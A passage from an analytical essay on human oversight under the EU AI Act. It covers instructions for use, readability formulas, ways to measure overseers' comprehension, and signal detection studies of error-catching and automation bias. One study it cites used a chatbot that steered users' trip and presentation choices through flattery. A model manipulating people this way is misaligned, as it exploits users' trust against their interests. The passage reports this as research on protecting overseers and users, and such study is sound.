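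The conflict is smaller if "complete" means containing everything on the list in paragraph 3 and "concise" means wording it briefly. Schnurr notes that Article 13 requires only a selection of what the provider must put in its technical documentation for the authorities, which suggests that the legislators did not want deployers to receive everything. In Schnurr's view, selecting and aggregating information makes it shorter and easier to understand, as long as enough detail remains for the deployer to draw meaningful conclusions. It can also protect trade secrets, which may give providers another reason to be brief. The Act does not specify how much detail is enough.

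*Recital 72*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, leans towards completeness. It calls for documentation containing "meaningful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information", but omits "concise". An assessor will also find it easier to identify an omission, by checking the manual against each item in paragraph 3, than to show that the manual is too long. Providers will therefore probably write long manuals.

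AESIA asks for information that is "concise and as complete as possible", which restates the problem, but its advice to move from the general to the particular partly solves it. The provider could show the short warning when an official opens a single parent's application and link it to the full text. Article 13 allows this, because the instructions may come "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise". However, most officials will read only the short warning, so the provider's choice of which limitations get a short warning will affect oversight more than anything in the full text.

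"Complete" can also conflict with "comprehensible". Schnurr gives the extreme example of a large language model, whose billions of numerical parameters specify it completely, though reading them would not help anyone understand it. The conflict between "correct" and "clear" is less obvious. For example, "about one in five" is clearer than "22%, probably between 16% and 29%", but it doesn't show how little data the provider had.

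Instructions can also become inaccurate over time. AESIA warns that a system's performance may decline as incoming data change, so an error rate measured on applications from 2019 to 2023 may no longer hold in 2028. It recommends a web page or wiki with a version log, and Schnurr proposes that providers update the instructions based on what deployers report from use. Both proposals are sensible, but an administration using the system then has to notice that the instructions have changed.

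### Examples and language

Recital 72 recommends illustrative examples where appropriate, for instance of a system's limitations and of its intended and precluded uses. The instructions for the aid system could describe a mother of two who lost her job in March, but the system still used her income from the previous year and rated the risk as low. This example would make the instructions longer, but it would show officials what the error looks like in a real file, which the percentages do not.

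The recital does not use the term "plain language", but it requires understandable information that takes into account "the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers". A provider may assume that a hospital doctor knows what hypoglycaemia is, but should not assume that a benefits official knows what a confidence interval is. This requirement is a better basis for plain writing than the recital's call for instructions in a language that the target deployers can easily understand, "as determined by the Member State concerned", which most naturally means that Spain can insist on Spanish.

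The provider must have a particular reader in mind, so an assessor can ask who that reader is and why the provider expects them to know the terms in the text. The Act contains no measure of whether that reader would understand it. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) presents a draft European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, as practical guidance. The standard may eventually help.

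### Who has to understand

Paragraph 2 requires instructions that are comprehensible "to deployers", but a deployer is usually an organisation, and different people in it may read different parts. In a public administration, the procurement team may study the accuracy figures, the lawyers the intended purpose and the IT department the maintenance schedule, while the official who confirms the amounts may never open the document.

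Article 14 applies to that official as one of the natural persons who carry out the oversight. If a data specialist at the administration's head office understands the instructions but the officials do not, the provider could claim to have met Article 13, even though the officials would still be unable to carry out the oversight described in Article 14.

The different wording may be deliberate. The legislators used "deployers" in Article 13 and "natural persons" in Article 14, and they made deployers responsible for training. On this reading, the provider writes for a competent organisation, which then explains the system to its own staff. The opposite reading relies on Article 13(1), under which deployers must be able to interpret outputs, because an organisation can do that only through the people who see the outputs. Schnurr observes that Article 13 addresses deployers and does not mention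 end users, but concludes that it must also help the people who use the system on the deployer's behalf.

Schnurr's conclusion is more convincing for the parts of the instructions that concern oversight and the meaning of outputs, because the overseer has to act on them. Applying it to the hardware requirements would make little sense. AESIA makes a similar division by audience. It wants officials to receive information about the system's performance in natural language, and technicians to receive it from a technical perspective.

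AESIA also wants the aid system to explain its decisions to the families, and the pump to explain its doses to patients. Article 13 does not require this, though it may be good practice. Article 86 separately gives people affected by some decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer.

### Literacy, competence and training

A provider can write shorter instructions if it knows what its readers have already learned. Two articles deal with readers' prior knowledge, and the 2026 amendment weakened one of them.

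Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It applies to AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones.

The change from ensuring literacy to supporting it is smaller than it may seem, because the old duty only required organisations to act "to their best extent". Organisations must still consider their employees' knowledge, experience, education and training, and the context in which they will use the system. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

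Authorities never enforced the old wording. It applied from February 2025, but national authorities were due to begin enforcing it in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from before the amendment. The new wording replaced it about a week before enforcement was due to begin.

Article 26 is stricter and more specific. Overseers of high-risk systems must have competence, training and authority, as well as "the necessary support", so a deployer cannot comply with Article 26 just by encouraging people to learn. The official who oversees the aid system must have the necessary training, regardless of Article 4's current wording on general AI literacy.

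Giving officials the instructions for use is unlikely to be enough. In its answers on AI literacy, the European Commission warned that asking staff to read them might be ineffective, and that Article 26 requires further measures for high-risk systems. It also said that Article 4 creates no obligation to measure what employees know. AESIA goes further in its guide to human oversight, recommending an evaluation alongside the training to make sure people have absorbed it.

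The training that is "necessary" depends partly on the instructions. Officials may need only an hour with the system if the instructions explain the 22% error rate well, but they need to be taught some statistics if the rate is given without explanation. When an official misunderstands, the provider can therefore blame poor training, and the administration can blame a poor manual.

A provider could prevent much of this dispute by stating the training it assumes, for example that officials know the benefit rules and have practised on twenty sample files. Paragraph 3 does not list such a statement, although one would fit under the oversight measures. An assessor could also use the statement to decide whom to recruit for a test.

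### What a readability score measures

A provider that wants a number to show that its instructions are comprehensible can get one in seconds from a readability formula. The best known is the Flesch reading ease score, which the writing expert Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. Scores between 60 and 70 conventionally count as plain English, and scores below 30 as very difficult.

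The concise warning about single parents has 20 words, 2 sentences and 29 syllables. That is 10 words per sentence and 1.45 syllables per word, so it scores 206.835 − 10.15 − 122.67, or about 74. A bureaucratic version of its first sentence might read: "Underestimation of exclusion risk is disproportionately prevalent among single parents." It also has 10 words, but 27 syllables, and scores about −32. The formula correctly gives this bad sentence a low score, and a provider could reasonably use it to find others like it.

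The score does not depend on what the words mean. If a translator mistakenly changed "too low" to "too high" in the warning, the score would still be 74, and officials would start reducing awards to families who already receive too little. The score would also stay the same if the words within each sentence were shuffled.

Short words can also be hard to understand. "The range is not a cap" scores 116, above the usual top of the scale, but an official reading it still does not know whether the range expresses uncertainty or a legal limit. The six syllables of "hypoglycaemia" lower the score of the pump's instructions, although every doctor who treats diabetes knows the word and a simpler substitute might be less precise.

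The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables, so it also misses much of what makes instructions usable. It cannot detect that the warning is on page 90, that a table has no labels or that the screen uses a different term from the manual. A writer can raise the score by splitting a long sentence in two and deleting the "because" that joined the halves, but readers may then understand less well why the precaution matters.

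Flesch fitted his readability formula to English. Spanish words tend to have more syllables, so José Fernández Huerta published an adaptation with different weights in 1959. A single minimum score for the whole Union would therefore be harder to meet in some languages than in others, even if the translations were equally clear.

Flesch derived the formula's weights from passages on which American schoolchildren had answered comprehension questions, so the score roughly predicts how difficult such readers will find a text on average. It cannot establish whether a Spanish benefits official has understood a particular warning about single parents. To find that out, someone has to question the official, as drug companies already do with readers of their medicine leaflets.

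## What comprehension is and how it can be measured

Questioning the official helps only if the questions test the relevant kind of understanding. An official may know what the manual says about single parents, know how the aid system actually treats them, or understand the range of €400 to €600 on the screen, but none of these guarantees the others. The official may also just feel that everything is clear. A provider that reports "users understood the interface" could mean any of the four.

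### Four things people call understanding

Understanding the instructions is the narrowest kind of comprehension. A doctor who can explain the sentence "the glucose sensor may send false readings" has understood that part of the pump's manual.

A correct picture of what the system can and cannot do, which psychologists call a mental model, may come from experience rather than from knowing the manual. An official who has never opened the manual may have learned from three hundred files that the aid system rates single parents too low. Interpreting an output means understanding a single case, such as whether a recommended dose already allows for the patient's next meal. Users can feel that they understand the system whether they have all of these kinds of understanding or none.

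Suppose a doctor answers every question correctly in a quiz on the pump, including one about faulty sensors. The next morning the screen shows a glucose reading that has doubled in five minutes and a correspondingly large dose, and the doctor approves it. The doctor understood the instructions and could state the system's limits, but did not recognise one of them in a real case. A colleague who failed the quiz and doesn't understand the system might still protect the patient by rejecting the same dose because it is three times what the patient usually takes.

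For testing purposes, comprehension is best defined as an overseer's demonstrated ability to state what the system can and cannot do and to interpret its outputs correctly. This definition matches points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) fairly well. It excludes the feeling of understanding, and it treats catching errors as separate because that requires attention, time and the willingness to object as well as comprehension.

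### What each measure picks up and misses

The easiest method is to ask people whether they understood. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) cite a review that found 16 scales for measaring AI literacy, of which only three required people to perform a task. They object that self-report measures what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself. Researchers still rely on it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 128 people, explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. People may have understood more, but both ratings would also rise if the explanations were fluent and wrong.

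Answers to knowledge questions are harder to fake. A tester can ask officials which families the aid system tends to rate too low, and mark the answers against a key. But people can recall a fact without using it. Peh and colleagues note that someone who knows AI models make things up may still miss a fabrication in their own work under time pressure. People can also guess the right answers to multiple-choice questions, which only detect misunderstandings the tester anticipated.

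Asking people to explain the system in their own words can reveal unexpected misreadings. An official who says "the range is what the family is allowed to get" has misread the system, which a rating of 5 out of 5 would have hidden. According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), such misreadings arise partly from what an explanation leaves out and partly from how the reader fills the gap. Asking for an explanation can also reduce false confidence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on language models as personal advisers, recounts Rozenblit and Keil's classic work on the "illusion of explanatory depth". People felt they knew how bicycles and zips work, but their confidence collapsed when they were asked to explain them in detail. However, the method favours articulate people, and some will repeat the manual's phrases without understanding them. Somebody also has to mark the answers,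 and two markers may disagree.

A prediction test is harder to bluff. The tester shows an official a new application and asks what range the system will propose, or whether the range would rise if the father lost his job. Researchers call this forward simulation. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites work by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading its explanations, yet predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. But someone can predict an output correctly and still not see that it is wrong. An official who has worked with the aid system for years may know that it will propose €400 for a single mother and may have come to think that €400 is the right amount.

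The remaining method is the seeded-error test, which gives overseers a mixture of right and wrong outputs and records which ones they object to. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* proposes studies of this kind, partly because understanding and automation bias are difficult to turn into testable standards. The test comes closest to measuring what oversight is for. But if an official misses a wrong amount, the result alone does not show whether the cause was a misleading screen, a misunderstood range or fatigue, so a provider that wants to fix the interface still needs the other measures.

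### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to object

An overseer who rejects every output will catch every error. A test that counts only the errors caught therefore rewards suspicion, as Peh and colleagues point out. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study tasks such as reading X-rays, deals with this problem by separately measuring how well people can tell targets from everything else and how ready they are to report a target.

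In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Sensitivity is how well overseers can detect errors. Response bias is their tendency to report an error, given how strong the evidence seems to them.

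The theory assumes that every output leaves the overseer with some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look plausible and some correct outputs look odd. The overseer sets a threshold and flags whatever exceeds it. Two proportions from the test are enough to estimate both quantities:

- The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags.
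- The false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the overseer flags.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups of impressions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the overseer flags wrong and right outputs at the same rate and so cannot tell them apart.

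The criterion c locates the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the overseer flags readily.

Suppose two officials each review 100 proposals from the aid system, 20 of them wrong and 80 right.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 16 | 18 |
| Right outputs flagged (of 80) | 8 | 40 |
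| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | −0.64 |

B catches two more errors than A, but also objects to half of the correct proposals. A is much better at telling correct proposals from incorrect ones. If A became suspicious enough to catch 90% of the errors, as B does, the model predicts that A would wrongly flag about 16 correct proposals, compared with B's 40.

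A is not necessarily the better overseer. If a missed error could kill a patient and a false alarm takes only a minute to check, a hospital might prefer B's caution. An overseer with A's ability to spot errors and a lower threshold for flagging them would suit it better than either. The acceptable balance depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, which the formulas do not measure.

This separation is useful for judging an interface. A screen that puts the income figure next to the proposed amount gives officials something to check and should raise d′. A constant warning that the output may be wrong will mostly shift c. Either design may raise the hit rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual scores, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can hide a shift in c. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the cues to an error must first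 be accessible and then be noticed. The provider almost completely controls whether the cues are accessible.

The method has practical limits. An overseer who catches all 20 errors has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers usually substitute a slightly lower value, here 0.975. The simple formulas also assume that the impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. More importantly, the tester must know which outputs are wrong. For unfairness, Langer and colleagues accept that someone must first choose a standard. The tester of the aid system would have to decide, before counting hits, whether a lower average award for single parents is itself an error.

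### Relying on the right outputs

Most overseers do more than flag. The official, for example, has to settle on an amount, and may move only part of the way towards the system's proposal. Research on advice measures how far a person moves with the weight of advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) defines this as the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If an official first thinks of €400, sees a proposal of €600 and settles on €500, the weight is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5.

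The number is the same whether €600 was right or wrong, so it measures the system's influence but not whether that influence was deserved. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites Schemmer and colleagues, who therefore measure reliance on right advice and on wrong advice separately. If the tester records each official's first answer, two counts are particularly informative: how often officials switched when they were wrong and the system was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the system was wrong. A good interface raises both counts, while one that merely persuades raises the first and lowers the second.

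People can also disagree with an output without acting on their disagreement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. Given one planted error and one correct rating, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time (chance would be 50%). Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of instances with a planted error and in 17% of instances without one. A tester who counted only revisions would have concluded that the experts hardly noticed the errors, while measuring only agreement would have missed how little their disagreement affected their decisions.

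### Experiments in which the measures came apart

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments that measured prediction and error correction in the same people. About 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw a black box, and the model used either two features of the apartment or eight. Every group saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation varied. Before starting, participants had to answer a question about how many features the model used.

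As expected, people who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting what the model would say. They did not follow the model any more closely than the black-box group, even though doing so would have improved their estimates. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Unexpectedly, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

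The team suspected information overload, and two later experiments fit that explanation. When participants estimated all the prices before seeing the model, those who were then shown its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The apartment with three bathrooms was invented and had no true price, and the participants were laypeople with little at stake, so the size of the effect would probably be different for doctors. But the result shows that an interface that makes a system easier to predict does not necessarily make its errors easier to catch.

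Later work has moved from formulas to explanations in ordinary language. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and an AI's moral judgement with its reasoning. They had planted errors in some of the reasoning, and they asked people whether it contained a factual or logical error. People flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the invented details and 39.4% of the omissions, but also 15.5% of the sound explanations. Counting flagged errors as hits and flagged sound explanations as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions and about 0.7 for omissions.

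Omissions barely affected what people thought of the system. Average agreement with its judgement fell from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale, and trust from 3.23 to 2.86. A confident tone made people less likely to find errors without changing their trust or agreement, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected this effect. Participants also learned from the question that there might be an error, a prompt they would not get in ordinary work. The difficulty people had in finding omissions is worrying for the aid system, because officials need to notice a missing income record or an uncounted child. A seeded-error test made up of glaring contradictions would make the interface look better than it is.

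Palod and colleagues gave school leavers eight difficult science and mathematics problems, each with an AI's answer that the participants could not easily check themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and participants were paid for judging correctly whether each one was right. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The last column below converts their results into d′, counting a verdict of "incorrect" as a flag.

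| What people saw with the answer | Rated it helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

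People most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though another model had written it after the answer was given. It also led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers. People who saw the full reasoning judged correctly 55.8% of the time when they found it helpful and 66.7% when they did not.

The d′ values do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning did about as well, but it also made people readier to accept any answer, so they accepted more wrong ones. With roughly 100 right and 100 wrong answers judged in each group, even the larger differences in d′ could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to performance.

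*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar gap in the same participants, who answered questions alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

Of these experiments, *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) is the closest to real oversight. In the study, 36 people who knew some Python completed six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail visibly in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the other two. The instructions had warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

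Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Participants' own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were still somewhat informative. The 16 who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Comparing ratings between participants revealed much less, because people use the scale differently. A provider could reasonably use such ratings to find the screens on which its own testers felt they were skimming, but an average of 4.2 out of 5 would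 not show that an interface works.

Participants who frequently used AI agents also caught no more defects than the rest. Advanced Python programmers, however, fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%. The groups were small, but the results suggest that an official's knowledge of benefit rules may matter more than general AI literacy for catching a wrong award.

### Why people miss rare errors

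In all of these experiments, the system made far more errors than it should in daily work. Few deployers would keep a system that was wrong in a fifth of cases. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so they may miss a larger share of the system's errors at work than in these experiments.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

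The main reason seems to be that people change their criterion for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was consistent. The effect was not reliably smaller among professional radiologists and security officers than among novices.

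The shift is partly reasonable from the overseer's point of view. In the test with 20 wrong proposals, overseer A raised 24 objections, of which 16 were justified. If only 10 of 1,000 proposals were wrong and A kept the same criterion, A would catch 8 errors and object to 99 correct proposals, so more than nine in ten objections would be groundless. Anyone in that position would start to object less. If A's criterion rose from 0.22 to 0.82, the hit rate would fall from 80% to about 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 3%, even though the same official was using the same screen and could tell right proposals from wrong ones as well as before (the same d′).

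Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because almost all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A doctor who sees one patient after another do well on the proposed dose receives similar feedback. A benefits official rarely learns whether an amount was right, so the effect may be weaker there. This is an extrapolation, since people in the studies searched images rather than read files.

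Adding people does not necessarily solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and the majority verdict of seven people was no better. A majority vote corrects mistakes that vary from person to person, but these students all leaned towards judging cells non-cancerous. They then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the ordinary images but varied it in the images on which people received feedback. When half the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of them in the ordinary images too.

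Alertness can also fade quickly. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues observed only six people in the second situation, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, a test that packs its errors close together may keep overseers looking for the next one.

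A hit rate from a test with many errors will therefore usually be too high. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compares a test with real screening on the same mammograms, taken from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. In the test, other radiologists recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women. Nobody had told these radiologists how common cancer was in the set, but the researchers believe that they gradually sensed it and lowered their threshold for recall.

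The figures imply a d′ of about 2.4 in the original screening and 1.3 in the test, so d′ did not carry over from the test to the workplace. This may be partly because the test readers, unlike the original radiologists, could not consult earlier images or patient history. A test of the aid system that leaves out the supporting documents could therefore overstate how many errors officials catch and understate how well they can distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

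One alternative is to hide a few known cases in ordinary work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes how researchers did this in a practice of 14 radiologists. The added cases raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case had been inserted. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory set where cancers were common. A realistic test requires many decisions, because at an error rate of 1% a tester needs 2,000 decisions to include 20 errors. A provider that raises the error rate to 20% to save time should publish that rate with the result, report false alarms as well as errors caught, and expect officials to catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the test.

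## Why design quality depends on the context of use

An overseer who catches most errors in a test may miss many at work, even with the same interface, because errors are rarer there. How well an interface works also depends on how experienced its users are, how much time they have for each case and what else they have to do. This raises the question of whether an interface has any quality independent of these conditions that an assessor could measure.

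### Usability as an outcome of use

Ergonomists, who study how people interact with equipment, treat usability as dependent on the users, their goals and the context of use, rather than as a property of the equipment. The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as how far specified users can use a system to reach "specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. Efficiency is the results relative to the time, effort and other resources spent. Satisfaction is how well the experience of use meets users' needs and expectations.

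The context of use consists of the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment, including the social and organisational environment. For the Spanish aid system, it might include an official with five years' experience, twelve minutes for each application, a second monitor for the family's documents and a manager who counts closed files.

ISO concludes that usability "is not an attribute of a product". A product's features can contribute to usability in a particular context, but no interface is good in itself. A display with three days of glucose readings may suit a diabetes specialist at a desk, but a doctor who checks it on a phone between two patients may not find the reading they need.

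The standard also uses the term "use error" rather than "user error", because "user error" implies that the user is to blame. A use error can result from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings, so it may be impossible to attribute the error to any one of them.

ISO's definition leaves the goals open, so it needs some adjustment to fit Article 14. If an administration's goal is to close forty files a day, a screen with a large "accept" button could be effective, efficient and popular. ISO treats the avoidance of harm as a separate outcome of use. Under Article 14, the definition of design quality has the same structure as ISO's, but the goals come from the five abilities in paragraph 4. User satisfaction matters less, though officials may find ways around a screen they dislike.

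### The argument from context

A sceptic can turn ISO's definition into an argument against assessing interfaces at all:

1. The quality of an interface varies with its users, their tasks and their surroundings.
2. The provider cannot know all of these in advance.
3. What varies with context cannot be assessed objectively.
4. Therefore, design quality cannot be assessed objectively.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* makes parts of this argument. It says that oversight may depend on context and warns that test results may not transfer from one setting to another. However, the paper does not accept the conclusion. It looks for a middle way between checklists and experiments, and points out that without testable standards virtually any design could count as compliant, because a provider could defend it in hindsight as the best possible option.

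The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3, so premise 2 matters only if premise 3 is false. Even then, premise 2 supports only a weaker conclusion, that a provider cannot establish before sale how good its interface will be everywhere people use it.

### One feature, different results

Considerable experimental evidence supports Premise 1. Much of it concerns designs that force people to think before they decide, known as cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

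Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click to see it, or make their own decision first. The table gives the share of meals for which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

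| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people without any AI still did much better on the same meals. The confidence score made no significant difference. Over all meals, the forcing designs were no better than immediate explanations, so losses when the AI was right must have roughly offset the gains when it was wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of answers were correct with an immediate explanation and about 67% with a forcing design.

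With these figures, the better design depends on how often the AI is wrong. At an error rate of 5%, people would be right about 69% of the time with immediate explanations and 65% with forcing, compared with 46% and 51% at an error rate of 40%. The two designs would perform equally well at an error rate of about 21%. This calculation is rough, because the gap between 72% and 67% could be due to chance and people behave differently when errors are rare. The ranking also depends on the goal, since forcing is better at every error rate if the only goal is to catch the AI's errors.

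How well a design works may also depend on its users. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy mental effort. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, forcing raised the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort most. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally.

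Later experiments have not always found a benefit. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example through flattery. Participants with no protection followed its steering in 71.7% of decisions. A well-timed warning that people could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. In one choice, half of the unprotected group picked a hotel that was worse rated and more expensive, compared with 13% of those who saw this warning. Those who had to write a reply to the same warning followed the steering in 63.0% of decisions, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups.

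Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment may have missed a small effect of the written reply. But the result shows that a provider cannot assume that more effort means better oversight. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Milder designs may avoid some of these problems. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in experiments on finding short routes and correcting texts.

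In three experiments in a medical setting, warnings also reduced people's tendency to adopt an AI's bias (Vicente and Matute, 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). These results do not show that an official will still read the same warning after seeing it on forty files a day for a year.

### Recommendations and alerts

The form of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, a biased AI strongly influenced participants when it told them what to do, but they kept to their own unbiased judgement when the same system only flagged a risk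 of violence.

An experiment with trauma clinicians suggests that a screen can support better decisions when it gives recommendations as well as information. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians decided whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Without AI, about 55% of decisions were correct. A display that summarised the patient's data produced no reliable improvement. When the display also gave recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong, about 65% of decisions were correct, and the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI.

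The recommendations may not explain all of the improvement. In cases with recommendations, answers that clinicians chose before the recommendation appeared were already correct 64% of the time, compared with 56% for equally early answers without AI. The difference between information alone and information with recommendations could also be due to chance. Still, the two experiments would lead a designer to opposite choices. That conflict is less surprising because the hotline experiment tested resistance to systematically biased advice, while the trauma experiment used advice that was usually right.

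The tasks, people and screens all differed across these studies, so it is hard to tell which caused the different results. One trial avoids this problem because it tested the same alert in several hospitals. The alert told clinicians that a patient had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It relied on a simple rule about blood values, so the results apply more to alerts in general than to AI. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* reports that, across all 6,030 patients, 21.3% of those with the alert died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without it.

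That average combined very different results from different hospitals. Physician's Weekly reported that at the two non-teaching hospitals among the six, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it. Two hospitals are too few to show that the lack of teaching caused the difference, and a difference in one part of a trial can arise by chance. But even if these hospitals had sicker patients overall, that would not explain the gap, because the trial compared patients with and without the alert in the same hospitals.

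Other trials of kidney alerts also disagree. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports better patient outcomes in seven non-randomised trials out of ten, and less favourable results in the three randomised ones. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no link between alerts and lower mortality, but the injury got worse in fewer patients when alerts were used. Whether an alert works therefore depends partly on whether the goal is to reduce deaths or to keep the injury from getting worse.

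### What the averages conceal

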